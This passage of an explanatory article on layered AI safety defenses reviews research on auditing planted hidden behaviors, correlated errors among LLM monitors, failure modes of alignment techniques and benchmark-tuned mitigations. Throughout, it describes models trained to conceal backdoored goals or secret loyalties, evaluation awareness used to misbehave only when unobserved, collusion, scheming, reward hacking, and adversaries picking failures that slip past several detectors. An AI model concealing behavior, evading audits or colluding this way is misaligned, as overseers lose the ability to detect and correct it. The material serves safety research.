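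Compared with the original model, the Pando models scored 85.7% on a test of general conversation and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with DPO to follow the same rules, which restored much of the lost performance. They then compared nine interpretability tools on the models before and after retraining. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. These are correlations, so the repaired abilities may not have caused the improvement, but damage to a model could plausibly make both questioning and the logit lens fail on it.

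Damage of this kind appears to be common. Wang and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who found that many published model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the originals. Some researchers reply that most of these models are still reasonably good assistants, and that the real problem for audits is that their planted behaviors are too conspicuous.

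An informal test of the document-trained AuditBench models supports that reply. It used smaller versions built on Qwen 3 14B and omitted the usual instruction to act as PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% answered prompts unrelated to AI or the model's identity, and about half of those also described the hidden behavior as if it were a documented fact.

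Other researchers have turned this leakage into an auditing tool. They sample many completions from the model, then rank them by how much more likely they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. The highest-ranked completions often reveal the planted behavior, and sometimes reproduce training examples word for word. The researchers report that an agent with this tool identified 73% of AuditBench behaviors on average, more than Sheshadri and colleagues achieved with any of their tools. But they regard the leakage as a flaw in the benchmark, because a future deceptive model would not have memorized a description of its own deception. A developer who chose tools by benchmark score would probably pick this one first, even though it could be among the least useful against real flaws.

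AuditBench also contained an accidental artifact at first. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs for strong concealment mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The affected models learned to continue past their own answers and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found such replies in about 20% of the 11,060 audits they checked, nearly all from models with strong concealment training. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with the problem fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. A detector could have used the invented replies to recognize a model with strong concealment training without learning anything about its hidden behavior.

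Some apparent misses may come from models that don't reliably show their stated behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 of the Qwen versions. To pass, a model had to show the behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. The prompts may have been a poor match for some of the behaviors, and the main AuditBench results use the Llama models. But if a behavior is too weak to appear when it should, every tool will miss it, and the joint miss rate will look worse than it is.

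### Conditions that an audit doesn't create

Behavioral tests can fail together for a different reason: they all depend on a model showing its flaw during the test. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to secretly support a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that did not.

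Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and making the model write the user's messages, and varied how much the auditor knew. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favored, all five techniques had a detection rate of 0% on every model. Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so a technique's true rate could be as high as about 12%. Petri's scores for the loyal models were close to those for ordinary ones, and a manual review confirmed that the loyalty never appeared in its conversations.

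Knowing the politician's name helped a little. At best, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 17% of one model's responses. With full knowledge of the politician and the conditions, Petri elicited loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But it also elicited loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits of the smallest ordinary model, so even then a positive result was not reliable evidence of secret loyalty.

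Each of the five techniques required the auditor to come close to the right subject, so an auditor who didn't know the subject would have gained almost nothing from using all five. A layer that used other information did better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read random samples of the training data and rate how concerning they were. It identified planted conversations even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. The conversations encouraged extreme acts, which probably made them easy to notice. An outside auditor also might not have access to the training data.

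Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize tests, could have the same effect on a much wider range of tests. A model that used it to hide misbehavior would be like one of Lamerton and Roger's models, except that it would misbehave only when it believed it was not being tested. Auditors could not create that condition through their choice of questions unless the test also convinced the model that it was in real use.

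Test recognition weakens defenses more when the same models recognize every test. Suppose ten behavioral tests each catch 30% of the misaligned models that fail to recognize them, independently of one another. If no model recognizes any test, fewer than 3% get past all ten. If each test has a separate 20% chance of being recognized by any given model, about 6% get past. But if one in five misaligned models recognizes all ten tests and the rest recognize none, about 22% get past. In that case, an eleventh test of the same kind would catch only about 3% of the remaining models.

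White-box tools might help here, since they could in principle find a flaw that a model isn't displaying. AuditBench offers little evidence on this. It confirmed that its models show their behaviors under test, so it doesn't test how the tools perform on a model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them. The closest cases are behaviors such as Contextual Optimism, which appear only under particular conditions, and the white-box tools did not help with those.

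### From planted flaws to real audits

Techniques can also fail to carry over from one planted version of a flaw to another. In the exercise where four teams investigated a model for Anthropic, the model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Three of the teams worked this out. Researchers also tried two unusual ways of sampling from the model. Making it write the user's messages revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of an assistant did so in 11.4%.

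*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the public replica of this model, built from Llama 3.3 70B. Both sampling techniques revealed the replica's objective until the researchers trained it not to confess, and then both almost completely failed. That training used only conversations with the model in its normal role as an assistant, so concealment learned against one kind of question also defeated two techniques that worked differently. The researchers ran each technique 100 times, and a technique with a 1.2% success rate would find nothing in that many attempts about 30% of the time, so the failure is clear only for third-person descriptions.

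One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder that had never been trained on the new model, still found a feature that became active when the model exploited scoring errors and when it read documents describing them. The researchers did not run another blind exercise, so they don't know whether auditors would have recognized what the feature meant. If so, the tool would have caught a flaw that both sampling techniques missed. But because the feature also responded to the documents, it could be a trace of how the researchers planted the objective.

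Some evidence suggests that work on planted flaws helps with real audits. The researchers who built the replica write that methods from the original exercise informed later audits of production models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) caught the three overt saboteurs mentioned earlier using the methods that Anthropic applies before releasing a model, so these methods are practical enough for a company to use. But neither result shows how often the methods catch flaws that nobody planted. The saboteurs were also not trained to conceal what they were doing, and that kind of training defeated most of the tools in AuditBench.

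## Do different models and different techniques fail in different places?

To keep layers from missing the same failures, a developer could build them on models from different companies or choose techniques that work in different ways. Researchers who compared language models' errors found that the errors overlapped more than one would expect for models from different companies. There is much less evidence about techniques, and most of it is expert judgment.

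### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Many detectors are language models instructed to look for failures, so two detectors could inherit the same weaknesses from those models. Counting how often two models agree is a poor test for shared weaknesses, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Two independent models that are each right half the time will agree on only 50%.

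Error consistency, a measure designed to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It compares the observed match with the expected match. The observed match is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. The expected match is what that share would be if their errors were independent.

error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

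If two models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. For two detectors with equal miss rates on a set of failures, error consistency equals the correlation r in the two-layer formula.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts error consistency to multiple-choice questions. The adapted measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while error consistency counts them as a match. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. For example, on a question with two options, a model that splits its probability 51% to 49% and one that splits it 49% to 51% have different top choices but behave almost identically.

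CAPA's observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. To find it for one question, multiply the models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. For the expected agreement, let P₁ and P₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and assume that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong answers. With n options per question:

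expected agreement = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)/(n − 1)

The last step in calculating CAPA is the same as for error consistency. Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is about 0.65, so if their observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models are no more alike than independent models with the same accuracy.

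Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain this trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. In theory it could have, since some questions may be hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written programs. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make models diverse.

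Two detectors can make more similar errors and still miss fewer failures jointly. If each misses 40% of failures and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both miss 20.8% of failures. If better models cut each miss rate to 10% but raised the correlation to 0.5, both would miss 5.5%. The second detector's residual catch rate would fall slightly, from 48% to 45%, even though it would miss far fewer failures overall.

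### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both answered incorrectly. Their data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both were wrong | Same answer if wrong answers were random |
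|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because one model may be an updated version of another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two.

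A shared developer or architecture explained only part of the overlap. On Hugging Face, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two models of average accuracy. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore produce less variety than the number of companies suggests.

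Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although good models may be more likely to choose wrong answers that are closer to correct. The measure also doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

Their hiring simulation is more like a layered defense. Twenty firms used language models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. Even when the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, though, so rejection by every firm was not necessarily a shared error.

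### A vote on Colombian law

Developers sometimes ask several models the same question and take the most common answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had made independent errors at their actual rates, the vote would have been right on more than 98%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

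The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. It did worse than the best model partly because it gave equal weight to much weaker ones, two of which were right less than 60% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude too much from this when they say that the models collectively know the answers but that no voting rule can recover them. Each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The same problem arises when a transcript is flagged if any detector flags it. Fifteen detectors that each flagged a random quarter of all transcripts would together catch 98.7% of failures, but they would also flag 98.7% of harmless transcripts.

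All 15 models missed five questions. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all 15 models missing any given question would have been less than one in a billion. But Manrique and colleagues found likely problems with some of those questions. One referred to a document that the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a disputed legal doctrine. Faulty test cases can therefore look like a blind spot that every model shares. A developer estimating a joint miss rate should examine the cases that every layer missed before trusting the estimate.

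Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups followed accuracy more closely than company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, this comparison included correct answers, so accurate models would have been grouped together even if their errors had been independent, an effect that CAPA is designed to remove.

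### Forecasting errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even higher correlations, using models now several generations old. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised it to 0.78. Spiro estimates that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), gives about 1.2.

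These numbers probably overstate how many mistakes the models share, because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. Suppose half of the questions resolve to yes, and two models make random forecasts that are independent of each other and of the outcomes. If each model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625, while the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. The models' errors will then have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions and the same calculation.

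Measuring the correlation separately for questions that resolved to yes and questions that resolved to no would avoid the problem. Developers should likewise compare detectors' misses only on real failures and their false alarms only on harmless cases.

Spiro's data contain other signs of shared error. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Their average bias in five subject areas also resembled that of Metaculus users before ChatGPT's release, so the models may have learned it from human writing. If so, human reviewers might share some of an AI monitor's blind spots. But five subject areas are too few to establish this, and the users' combined forecasts were much more accurate than any model's.

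### What the studies imply for safety detectors

None of these studies tested a safety detector. A model may get a legal question wrong because it never learned about a court ruling, while a monitor may miss sabotage because of its instructions or because its threshold is too high. Developers can vary the instructions, thresholds and information each monitor receives, even if all the monitors use the same model. However, detectors might share more failures than the models in these studies did, because nobody was trying to fool those models, while an attacker might deliberately look for inputs that defeat several detectors.

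Agreement on wrong answers is also hard to apply to detectors. A multiple-choice question can have several wrong answers, but a detector can get a failure wrong only by not flagging it. Two detectors that miss the same failure therefore always agree, so the 60% on Helm and the 87% on Colombian law have no equivalent for detectors. How often both detectors miss is more important, and CAPA is more useful for this because it reduces to error consistency for yes-or-no decisions.

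The studies are still a good reason to test a second company's model before treating it as an independent layer. Karne's experiment provides more direct evidence, since most pairs of safety monitors missed the same cases more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

Shared errors could also make a monitor less useful for checking another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen when a judge would have made the same mistake and so marks the wrong answer as correct. A monitor could miss an honest error in the same way. It is less clear that it would miss deliberate sabotage, because the monitored model would recognize the error it was choosing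 to make.

But choosing models only for their differences could be a mistake. In another of Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, firms did best at hiring strong applicants when they used the latest model from each company. Those models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared techniques by the conditions that could make each one fail. They considered only methods of training or designing AI systems and left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so their analysis covers mitigations, not detectors.

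Three of the seven techniques fit easily into current training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor and ideally outperforms it.

The other four differ more from one another. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes those patterns to influence the model's behavior. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts the world but does not pursue goals in it. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among AI assistants, trains a better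 assistant on the results, and repeats the process to make the assistants more capable.

Dung and Mai selected seven conditions that might defeat more than one technique:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
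- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine their oversight.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Evaluation: checking a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: a model applies its alignment training to new situations in a dangerous way.

In the table below, "yes" means Dung and Mai think the technique could fail under that condition, and a question mark means they consider it unclear whether it could.

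| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
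| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical entries, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai say the failures overlap because all three techniques use the standard training process and rely on feedback that is easier to give than the task is to perform. By this analysis, a developer who used all three would have much less protection than one might expect from three techniques.

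### Why Dung and Mai favor debate with representation engineering

Debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses in the table. Representation engineering might fail if a deceptive model learned to trick it, but debate is supposed to expose deception, because each system has a reason to point out the other's false claims. Debate might fail if the two systems colluded or if the human judge couldn't follow their arguments, but representation engineering doesn't rely on competing systems or on a judge who can follow them. Dangerous generalization is the only condition in the table that clearly threatens both.

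Representation engineering combined with Scientist AI would do even better, since no failure mode in the table clearly applies to both. Dung and Mai give more attention to debate because they expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies that fear falling behind would probably not use it. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to develop it.

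Debate may not combine easily with representation engineering. Developers can apply representation engineering to a model that has already learned most of its abilities, but debate, as Dung and Mai describe it, assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. They therefore recommend research on adding debate to standard training, and say it is still an open question whether debate works in practice.

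They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, it would be useful to have a training method ready that makes this less likely. A technique can therefore be worth developing even if it would catch nothing when added to the current layers.

### How reliable the table is

The entries are judgments, not probabilities, and Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under the condition. If two techniques each had an independent 10% chance of failing when models were deceptive, both would fail in 1% of those cases, but if each had a 90% chance, both would fail in 81%. The table would look the same either way, though adding the second technique would be very valuable at 10% and nearly useless at 90%.

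Counting failure modes also gives likely and unlikely conditions the same weight, and techniques with different failure modes can still fail together if those conditions share a cause. For example, deception threatens representation engineering, and collusion threatens debate. Suppose each condition has a 20% chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. But systems that pretend to be aligned might be especially likely to collude, and if they always did, the chance that both techniques would be in danger would be 20%.

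Cost differs from the other conditions because it can keep a layer from being deployed at all, rather than making a deployed layer fail. A developer who refuses to pay for debate is left with only representation engineering, which Dung and Mai consider vulnerable to early deception.

Some of the entries conflict with Dung and Mai's own explanations. The inconsistencies were already in Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint, and they remain in the version that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published in its conference proceedings in July 2026:

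| Technique | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Not vulnerable to deception or collusion | May be prone to both |
| Representation engineering | Vulnerable to dangerous generalization | One passage calls this a key failure mode, but another says that deception is the only one |
| Scientist AI | Unclear whether extreme or sudden gains in capability are a problem | Says that they are a failure mode |

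The most significant of these conflicts is over iterated amplification. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two, and it shares deception and dangerous generalization with representation engineering. This would strengthen the case for debate, because Scientist AI would then be the only other technique in the table that avoids early deception. If representation engineering avoids dangerous generalization, combining it with debate would leave no clearly shared failure mode. But Dung and Mai give a specific reason for that risk, which is that training a model against its own internal signals might teach it to deceive more effectively. They also conclude that all but one of the techniques are prone to dangerous generalization, which agrees with the table.

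The claim that debate withstands deception depends on mathematical results about idealized debates in which honest strategies win. Dung and Mai write that debate can uncover deception "if successful", but this leaves open whether it would succeed against a deceptive model, which is what a developer needs to know.

Experiments can reveal overlap between techniques that is hard to predict from their descriptions. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects on a model's behavior. Goel and colleagues suggest comparing models after different safety interventions to find out which interventions really differ. AuditBench gives another reason to make such comparisons,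 since text-based and internal auditing tools all did worse on the same kinds of models.

### When safety evidence shares a flaw

Even if two techniques have different weaknesses, the evidence that they work may depend on the same assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines this problem in a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. It discusses how developers would combine many research results into one overall safety assessment, in this case an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

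Ten papers might each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI models behave. The combined assessment could then be badly wrong even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming, and each of the ten papers reports a result that is half as likely from a scheming model as from an honest one. If the results are independent, together they reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming model would then produce the same results as an honest one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change it. As in the example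 of ten layers with a common cause, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the shared theory is false.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated uncertainty. Research agents may share training data, reward systems or even weights. Human reviewers may share biases. The research itself may rely on common methods and concepts. Human research has some of these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect more correlation when copies of one model do much of the work. AI agents could also produce so many papers that reviewers would find it harder to notice how the papers depend on one another.

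Checking pairs of papers would not be enough, just as checking pairs of layers is not enough when there are three or more. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

An assessment based on a few decisive experiments would be easier to check than one based on hundreds of weak results. But if an AI agent chose the experiments, the developer would have to trust its choice. Another option is Bayesian belief networks, which represent how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They can include known connections, such as two papers that use the same interpretability tool, but they don't reveal an assumption that nobody has noticed.

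Debate might not solve this problem either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into a chain of logical steps so that a judge can check a single disputed step, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related estimates. They know of no existing method like debate that handles the relationships between such estimates well.

Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how correlated the evidence is in any real safety assessment. They propose testing whether AI agents can accurately predict sets of related events, which would show how well the agents combine correlated evidence in cases where researchers know the answers.

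## What happens when one layer changes which failures reach the next?

A detector's catch rate depends on which failures it is tested on. If another layer acts first, the detector receives a different set of failures and may catch a much smaller or larger share of them. Developers therefore can't measure two layers separately and multiply their miss rates to find what share of failures will get past both.

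### Easy and hard failures

Suppose a model would produce 100 failures, 80 easy to deal with and 20 hard. A mitigation prevents 75 of the easy failures and none of the hard ones. A detector catches 90% of easy failures and 10% of hard ones, so of all 100 failures it would catch 72 easy ones and 2 hard ones, or 74%.

The mitigation leaves 25 of the 100 original failures, 5 easy and 20 hard. The detector catches 74% of the original failures but only 6.5 of these 25, so its residual catch rate is 26%. The other 18.5 get past both layers, whereas multiplying the layers' miss rates on the original failures (25% and 26%) predicts only 6.5.

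The effect reverses if the mitigation removes the hard cases. Each mitigation in this table prevents 75 failures, and the detector is the same throughout:

| Failures prevented | Failures left | Share the detector catches | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 easy | 5 easy, 20 hard | 26% | 18.5 |
| 60 easy, 15 hard | 20 easy, 5 hard | 74% | 6.5 |
| 55 easy, 20 hard | 25 easy | 90% | 2.5 |

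Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates is correct only when the mitigation prevents the same share of easy and hard failures. Otherwise, the error is the covariance of the two layers' miss rates across failures, which is 0.12 in the first row (the 12 extra failures) and −0.04 in the last.

The first row resembles Karne's experiment, in which safety monitors did worse on the requests that safety training had not already dealt with.

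Counting failures can also hide how much danger remains. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method of checking software could find many faults but barely improve reliability if those faults rarely make the program fail. They therefore also weight each fault by how often it causes a failure. Failures can be weighted by harm in a similar way. If each hard failure does ten times as much harm as an easy one, the first mitigation and the detector together stop 81.5% of failures but only about 36% of the harm.

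### Failures that a mitigation hides

In the example, the mitigation changes the mix of failures but not the failures themselves, so the detector still catches 10% of the hard ones. A real mitigation might also change when a failure appears, and a detector that worked well before might then miss it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. The remedies were mixing the harmful training data with ordinary data, training on ordinary data afterwards, and adding text to the training prompts that presents the bad behavior as acceptable. All three reduced or eliminated misalignment on the standard test questions, but the models still misbehaved when the questions resembled the harmful training data.

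In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code.

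An audit that used only the standard questions would add little after such a mitigation. If 0.4% of answers were misaligned, an auditor who read 100 answers would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one misaligned answer. The same audit might easily expose a model trained only on insecure code, so testing the audit on that model would greatly overstate its value as a second layer.

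The experiments were small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues think the remedies may still be worth using because they also reduced misbehavior on questions that resembled the training data. The researchers did not train any model against a detector, but doing so carries a similar risk, because the training may remove the signal the detector relies on without fixing the failure.

### Tuning on a shared benchmark

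The way developers choose layers can also lead those layers to miss the same failures. Suppose half of real failures are familiar, meaning they resemble failures in the benchmark, and the other half are unfamiliar. Some available detectors catch 80% of familiar failures and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while others do the reverse, so each detector catches half of real failures overall.

A developer who picks the two detectors with the highest benchmark scores will get two that are good at familiar failures but both weak on unfamiliar ones. If their misses are independent within each group of failures, they will jointly miss 4% of the benchmark but 34% of real failures. A pair with one detector of each kind would miss 16% of both.

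Tuning can do the same thing to detectors that started out different. Each team keeps the changes that raise its score, and the score doesn't drop when a change makes the detector worse at catching unfamiliar failures. A limit on false alarms makes this worse, because a team that makes its detector more sensitive to familiar failures may have to make it less sensitive to everything else to stay under the limit.

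In Popov and Littlewood's model of programs tested on a shared suite, any remaining failures must be on inputs outside the suite. Testing could in principle make the remaining inputs more equal in difficulty, which would bring the programs closer to failing independently, or less equal. Popov and Littlewood left open what kind of testing would make them more equal.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

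In August 2026, Anthropic published the fullest test so far of mitigations tuned on benchmarks, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing).

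For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. It never saw the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

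Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The best methods closed between 26% of it, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The researchers then checked whether the improvements extended beyond the benchmarks that the agents had used:

- On a separate benchmark that the agents never saw, the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures did better than the original model.
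- In conversations with the automated auditor Petri, lasting one, three or five turns, the selected methods did better on almost every failure and at almost every length.
- The improvements also held when the researchers applied the methods to other models, 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

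The improvements depended on using several benchmarks. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one, their best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it made the model worse. The researchers repeated the test for jailbreaks with three teams, each using a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on the benchmark it used, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

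Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For deception, the researchers used Petri to audit four methods from different parts of the ranking. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, so moving from the mid-ranked method to the top-ranked one may have brought no safety gain that Petri could measure. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method was slightly better than the mid-ranked one.

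The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a test on jailbreaks, five agents each started from a different human idea. Their methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. Developers who run several such searches on the same benchmarks to get complementary mitigations could end up with several versions of one mitigation.

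Requiring novelty may help. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently surprising, benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. In Petri's audits, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Novel and ordinary methods would be useful together if they left different failures behind, but nobody measured whether they did.

Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to catch agents that cheated, but they did not test any detector on the failures that remained in the trained models. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the distance, so roughly 18% of the failures remained. Suppose a detector caught 60% of the original model's deceptive answers. If it also caught 60% of the remaining ones, about 7% of the original failures would get past both layers. If it caught only 10% of the remaining ones, about 16% would.

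In runs on larger models, the researchers rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognize a test, which removes one way a mitigation could weaken later audits. They also tuned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it came close to the released version's score. But they used Petri both to choose the training data and to measure the result, so the result is weaker evidence that the improvement would hold elsewhere.

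The mitigations also lowered scores for following precise instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a consistent decline is unlikely to be chance. The study did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

### When a system can choose how to fail

A joint miss rate averages over some mix of failures, but a system that understood its safeguards might choose which failures to produce. One critic of Dung and Mai's analysis argues that correlations between failures are irrelevant, because an intelligent adversary can make layers fail together when they normally would not. The critic accepts that the analysis may be useful for current systems.

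Suppose there are three equally common types of failure, and two detectors whose misses are independent within each type:

| Type of failure | Detector 1 misses | Detector 2 misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 26.7% | 13.3% |

The joint miss rate equals the product of the two average miss rates, so the misses are uncorrelated. But a system that produced only type C would get past both detectors 30% of the time, and the misses would still be uncorrelated because they are independent within type C. So the critic is right that low correlation on a benchmark doesn't limit what an adversary can achieve.

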